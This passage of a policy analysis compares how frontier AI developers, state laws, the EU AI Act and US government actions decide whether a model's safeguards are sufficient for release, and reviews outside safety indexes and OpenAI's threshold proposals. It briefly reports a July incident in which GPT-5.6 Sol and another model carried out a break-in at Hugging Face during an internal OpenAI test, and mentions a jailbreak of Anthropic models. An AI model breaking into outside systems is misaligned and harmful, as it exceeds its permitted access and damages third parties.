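OpenAI leads on risk assessment because it tests for a broader range of dangers and works with a more varied group of outside testers, although the top three companies' scores all round to the same letter grade. Anthropic leads in the other five domains.

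The governance domain's title is a little misleading, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers thought OpenAI's treatment of staff had not matched its policy, and they had similar doubts about Google DeepMind, citing complaints of retaliation. Employees who can speak safely may well alert a board to a bad decision, but a good whistleblowing policy gives nobody the power to stop a release. If the letter grades are converted to numbers, this domain accounts for more than a third of Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI.

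The question of who accepts risk falls under a different domain, Safety Frameworks, where risk governance is one of four indicators. If the reviewers weighted the four equally, risk governance would account for about 4% of a company's overall grade. Anthropic received a B- in that domain, one step above OpenAI's C+.

The reviewers credited Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Officer, outside compliance checks and outside reviews of its Risk Reports. They marked OpenAI down because its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommends removing that power. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership, and they wanted the company to appoint an executive risk officer and accept independent audits.

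One reviewer qualified Anthropic's grade, writing that the company's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also objected to similar changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and thought that rules tied to competitors' behaviour encourage all companies to lower their standards together.

The published reasons for the Safety Frameworks grades do not mention that OpenAI's board committee can halt a release. Counting this power might have raised OpenAI's grade, though the reviewers could reasonably have asked for evidence that the committee uses it.

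A company's promises and its practice can also affect its grades differently. The index lists Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits among its strengths, yet under Risk Assessment one reviewer wrote that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. It was the only company to disclose the relative timing of the two, so its openness revealed a weakness that the others may share.

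Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on governance has narrowed from two full grades to one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic an A- in that domain and OpenAI a C-. Anthropic still had the best score in every domain in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December. The panel has since gained a member, which could account for some of the later change.

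The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it isn't a neutral observer. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which has often criticised OpenAI. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but their grades are confidential, so readers can't check whether any one reviewer raised or lowered a company's overall grade.

### An analysis of OpenAI's framework alone

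Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examining what version 2 of the framework would stop OpenAI from doing. They used affordance theory, which deals with the actions that an object makes possible or prevents, and sorted each provision by how strongly it pushes people towards an action or away from it. A provision might allow, encourage, request or, most strongly, demand an action, or it might discourage or refuse one.

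They first compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that OpenAI left most of them out of its priorities for testing. They then examined the powers of the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. In their reading, the framework requests safety measures without requiring them, allows the chief executive to override or bypass the advisory group, and gives the group no way to block a decision.

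The finding about the chief executive is sound and follows from OpenAI's own text. The broader claim, that the framework guarantees nothing, rests partly on the observation that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That applies equally to any company's voluntary policy, so it can't show that OpenAI's is worse than others. It also seems inconsistent with the rest of the analysis, which treats the same document as strong enough to deny the advisory group a veto but too weak to require a safety test. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, which gives the document more force than it had when the study appeared.

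Coggins and colleagues also wrongly stated that Sam Altman co-led the board's Safety and Security Committee. They cited the announcement of May 2024, but he had left the committee that September. The error weakens their argument that the committee lacked independence, but it doesn't affect their account of what the framework lets the chief executive do.

### Where the rankings change

Outside assessors agree most clearly about Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for describing its governance structure, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not identify who could halt a deployment, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes the same criticism. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence. Still, anyone can check the point by looking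 for a named decision-maker in the framework.

Meta's ranking varies much more between raters. Stelling and colleagues gave it 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues say they rewarded explicit commitments in the frameworks, where Meta is more definite about threats and monitoring. Other raters also count safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. A company's ranking therefore depends partly on how much weight a rater gives to its written policy compared with its safety work and record.

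Companies can rank differently even on two parts of governance. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed xAI second of five companies for decision-making, at 40%, and last for advice and challenge, at 4%. OpenAI's results were nearly the reverse, with 28% for decision-making and the highest score, 53%, for advice and challenge. Averaging the two scores would hide the difference between a company with clear lines of responsibility and one whose executives have to listen to objections.

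No rater has seen the meetings in which companies decide to release models. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, but the institute had to assume that official reports were truthful. Companies may also break their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Evidence collection for the 2026 index ended before the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra, so the grades do not reflect the hardest tests yet of OpenAI's rule.

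### Approval at five other large developers

A company that gets less attention might have a stronger check. The Future of Life Institute does not grade Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA, so the best comparative evidence on them covers their frameworks as they stood in 2025.

At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the decision. The company also says its framework is subject to independent internal audit, for which Stelling and colleagues gave it 50%, the highest score on that criterion. Internal auditors in a large company often report to the board, which can protect them from the managers they examine. But it is unclear whether Microsoft's auditors would judge the risk from a model or only confirm that staff had followed the procedure, and an audit doesn't delay a launch. Microsoft says that learning from outside reviewers is valuable but doesn't commit to an outside audit.

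Amazon's testers must report any model that crosses a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the team developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The evidence therefore reaches people with authority, two of whom do not run the development team. But all three are company insiders, and the senior vice-president has an obvious interest in releasing the model.

NVIDIA describes risk management teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", but it doesn't define their roles, so outsiders can't tell whether intervening means blocking a release or asking for another test. A team that could block a release over the objections of the product's managers would be a useful internal check. NVIDIA does commit to regular safety drills, which few other companies do.

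Meta published a new version of its framework in April 2026. Under this version, Meta would classify a model as critical if, for example, continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, so on paper the rule covers development as well as release. But the reviewers for the 2026 index found no board power over deployment decisions and recommended that Meta set up audits of its framework. Under the 2025 version, a leadership team took part in decisions, and Meta would consult outside experts "where relevant".

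xAI has the weakest arrangements of the five, at least in the framework it published in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. They considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" as a result, even though some of them are numerical. The company had also retreated on outside testing. In February 2025 it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it promised only that it "may" give vetted testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI replaced this framework after the index had stopped collecting evidence, so these criticisms may not all still apply.

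GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as companies that judge risk partly by how much they add relative to competitors' models.

### Stronger promises from smaller developers

Some smaller companies promise more than the leading developers on some criteria. On 24 of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used, a company outside the five they regard as leading the field in capability scored highest. A developer that copied the best existing governance provision on every criterion would score 75%, compared with Anthropic's 49%.

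G42 commits to annual external audits of whether it has followed its framework. It scores 90% for this, compared with Anthropic's 75%, although both companies limit the audit largely to compliance. An auditor could report that G42 had skipped a required test but could not keep the model off the market. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which might explain why the document fits their criteria so well. Their score reflects only the commitment, and neither their study nor METR's survey establishes whether an audit has ever taken place.

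Naver promises instead that its board or the board's risk management committee will make the final decision. This goes further than Anthropic's rule for an ordinary release. Directors can be more independent than the managers who built a model, but a board may include those managers and is still part of the company. The published scores also don't show whether Naver's directors have ever refused a release.

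Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A board can easily promise to make the final decision when none of the company's models is near a dangerous threshold, but the promise is harder to keep when a model has crossed one, a competitor has already launched something similar, and the directors have to decide whether to wait.

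## What law and governments add to self-judgment

California law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers still decide for themselves whether their safeguards are sufficient. New York and Illinois will impose similar requirements in 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The European Union can restrict a model that is already on the market. In June 2026 the US government blocked access to two of Anthropic's models, but it used an export law to do so.

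A law can require a company to publish its rule, so that outsiders can read it, and to follow the rule, so that a court can punish a breach. An auditor can also examine the evidence behind a decision. But the company still makes the final decision unless someone else has the power to forbid a release.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies most strictly to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

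The law requires developers to describe these practices but sets no minimum standard for them. A developer could presumably comply by writing that its chief executive reviews the safeguards and that it consults outsiders when it sees fit. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

Only the state attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The law gives the attorney general no express power to stop a release. It protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach to the attorney general, who might otherwise never hear of it.

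A developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after the company has used it.

The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets the California law. Breaching the Preparedness Framework alone may therefore no longer violate the law's duty to comply, although a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk could still break the law. Google DeepMind has no separate document for legal compliance, so California would presumably hold it to its Frontier Safety Framework.

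SB 53 is stricter than the companies' own rules in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is not another foundation model. The developer of the invented model could not use this exclusion merely because a rival's model gives novices the same help. It could still release its model, because the law doesn't limit how much catastrophic risk a company may accept.

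### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles the California law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

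In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition would have given courts grounds to examine the risk itself, though usually after the company had made its own decision. Later amendments removed it.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The first audits are due in 2028. An annual audit can reveal that a company has been breaking its rules for months. But the law does not appear to require an auditor's approval before a release, so a model may be in use for most of a year before an auditor looks at it.

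### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm across society. Developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

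Each company writes and applies its own criteria. OpenAI uses three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, covers a model that gives meaningful help to novices. The tiers make it easier to compare models' abilities, but they don't define how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

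The Code involves outsiders more than SB 53 does. Signatories must have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process or the company can't find anyone qualified. They must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk and explains how they decided. The AI Office may therefore know which body at Google is the "appropriate governance function", even though the public does not.

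Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers let a public body decide for itself whether a model is safe enough and act on that decision, which no official in California can do under SB 53. But developers do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. If the developer of the invented model submitted a persuasive report and launched the next day, customers could use the model for months before an evaluation was complete.

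### What an auditor could establish

Suppose a company has released the hypothetical model, which refused 97 of 100 harmful requests, and an auditor has full access to the company's records. The auditor could check fairly easily whether staff followed the procedure, but would find it much harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

| Company's rule | What an auditor could check | What would still need judgment |
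|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records why the remaining risk is acceptable and when that might change | Whether the record exists and when staff wrote it | Whether the reasons are good enough |
| Google DeepMind's governance function accepts the risk before external release | Who accepted it, and on what date | Whether the risk was low enough to accept |
| Anthropic's biological classifiers are at least as hard to defeat as its first ones | How both did against the same attacks | Whether those attacks were a fair test |

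If the company released the model despite missing its pass mark of 99, the auditor could report a clear breach. If an executive had lowered the mark to 97 the day before, the release would comply with the rule, though the auditor could find out who lowered it and ask why. California's duty to publish changes would probably not cover this change, because OpenAI's pass marks are not part of its published frameworks.

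"Sufficiently minimize" and "an acceptable level" set no figure that an auditor could compare with 97. An auditor could still object in an extreme case, such as when the company declared the safeguards sufficient even though its own staff had written that they would fail. Auditors can also check whether the evidence supports a conclusion, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. This is more useful than checking dates and signatures, but the auditor needs technical expertise and permission to question the company's reasoning.

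Audits may also have some effect before they begin. Staff who know an outside auditor will read their justification have a reason to write a better one, and an executive may hesitate to approve a weak case that will stay on file.

### Government testing before release

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models by agreement with the developers. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, examined Astra before its release, but OpenAI decided what to do with the findings. The institute has no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch.

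In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), developers may give US officials up to 30 days with their most capable models before any trusted partner gets access. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance (R Street Institute, *The Fable Fiasco*).

The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Outsiders therefore could not judge how demanding the tests were or learn what officials would do if a model failed.

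A government can also limit testing by its allies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers new models until US officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Its stated aim was to ensure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). The request is understandable if a model can find flaws in American networks. But the British institute had produced some of the most troubling findings about Astra, and a delay could leave it less time to test the next model before release.

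### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Officials were concerned about a reported way to jailbreak the models. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and common to other companies' models. The company and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough, and the government's view prevailed.

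The order's legal basis was unclear at first because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security, a law and policy journal, named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* later identified a section of that Act which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either model with a foreign national anywhere in the world.

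Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act authorized the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed more doubt. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a customer who uses a model sees only its answers. The order applied to the models and did not specify which answers would contain controlled information.

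On 26 June the Commerce Department let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak technique. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

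The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). No public report identifies a legal order behind the request. OpenAI complied, and Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The company argued that this should not become the normal way to release a model, because people who defend computer systems would have to wait for better tools.

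The July 2026 CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* described officials choosing which organisations could use future models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. But a company would probably find it hard to refuse a government request just after watching a competitor lose its best models for 18 days.

These cases show that a government can stop a frontier release within hours, whatever the company thinks of its own safeguards. They also show that controlling access is not enough. Even careful vetting of customers could not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which GPT-5.6 Sol and another model carried out during a test inside OpenAI.

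The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that the order against Anthropic amounted to the compulsory pre-clearance that the president's executive order had ruled out, and that it involved even less process than the voluntary scheme. This criticism is persuasive because Anthropic had no published standard to meet and outsiders could not check whether the government treated similar models alike.

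The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let them be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No public evidence proves that the dispute influenced the June order, but it gave people a reason to doubt that the order was only about safety.

### Who should judge

Developers know their models better than anyone else. Their staff watch a model through months of training, while Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. An outsider with so little time might approve a dangerous model or hold up a safe one over a misunderstanding. But OpenAI controlled how long Apollo had, so the gap in knowledge is partly the companies' choice and could shrink if they gave outsiders more access.

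Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty. The full case for a model's safety may describe how to defeat its safeguards, or contain research that competitors want to copy. Spies would have good reason to target an agency that held such files for every leading developer. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, partly solve this problem because the evidence can stay on the company's premises. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to use them. Amodei wants legislation to include them, along with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits.

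How long a review delays a release depends largely on when the review starts. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first announced that the model might be Critical, so a 30-day review starting on the day of that announcement would have delayed the release by only three days. A review starting after OpenAI finished its own work would have delayed it by a month, during which security teams would have gone without the model and competitors could have moved ahead.

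Developers can also argue that one person should answer for a release, because if a regulator approves a model that later causes harm, the company and the regulator may each blame the other. That danger is real, but an outside veto doesn't have to remove the company's responsibility. Drug companies need a regulator's approval before they sell a new medicine, and patients can still sue a company that hides side effects.

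There is a case for an outside judge even if executives are honest. A chief executive who delays a launch can see the lost sales within weeks, but no accounts record the attack that the delay prevented. The people who would suffer in that attack have no part in the decision. A standard like "sufficiently minimize" usually allows more than one reasonable reading of the evidence, and an honest person in this position may come to believe the more convenient one.

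Some of the industry's leaders now accept much of this argument. In June, Amodei described transparency laws as "not enough" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026). He later warned in an essay that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (covered by Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

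On balance, the arguments for self-judgment make a stronger case for designing outside review carefully than for doing without it. The June order shows why the design matters. Commerce officials were independent of Anthropic, but they applied a standard that nobody else could see. An outside judge with no published standard has as much discretion as a chief executive and may know less about the model.

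### OpenAI's proposals for outside assessment and shared thresholds

In 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was important for companies like itself to "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published two years later, left outside assessment to OpenAI's discretion.

In September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory federal safety rules, including common tests and independent assessments, for the few companies that develop the most capable models. He also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and awaited the governor's decision. One of them, SB 813, would set up a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and another, AB 1405, would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Lehane wrote that the recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI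 to change its mind about some of the bills it now supported.

SB 813 and AB 1405 could make outside assessors more competent and more independent. As Lehane describes them, neither would require a developer to get an assessor's consent before a release. OpenAI would prefer Congress to require assessments, so that qualifications, security and access to sensitive information are the same across the country. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common ways of reporting incidents, nationally and internationally.

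OpenAI went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as people become more capable and confidence in safety grows, but developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" at each threshold before continuing.

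If all developers had to stop at the same point, each could spend longer on safety without falling behind the others. Anthropic's main argument for dropping its unconditional promise to pause would then no longer apply, provided that the other leading developers did stop.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, about as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity could help regulators compare models from different companies if all the models were tested on the same text. But it tracks capability, and a low score is no evidence that anyone can control the model.

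*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define the first threshold. The proposal also does not specify what evidence a developer would need to pass, who would review it, or who could require a pause. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point, but "sufficient safeguards" is no more exact than "sufficiently minimize".

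OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It could start with its own models by publishing how far it will let monitorability decline, a limit it did not state when it released Astra. Other developers could then adopt or dispute that figure. OpenAI does not need a new law or its competitors' agreement to publish it.
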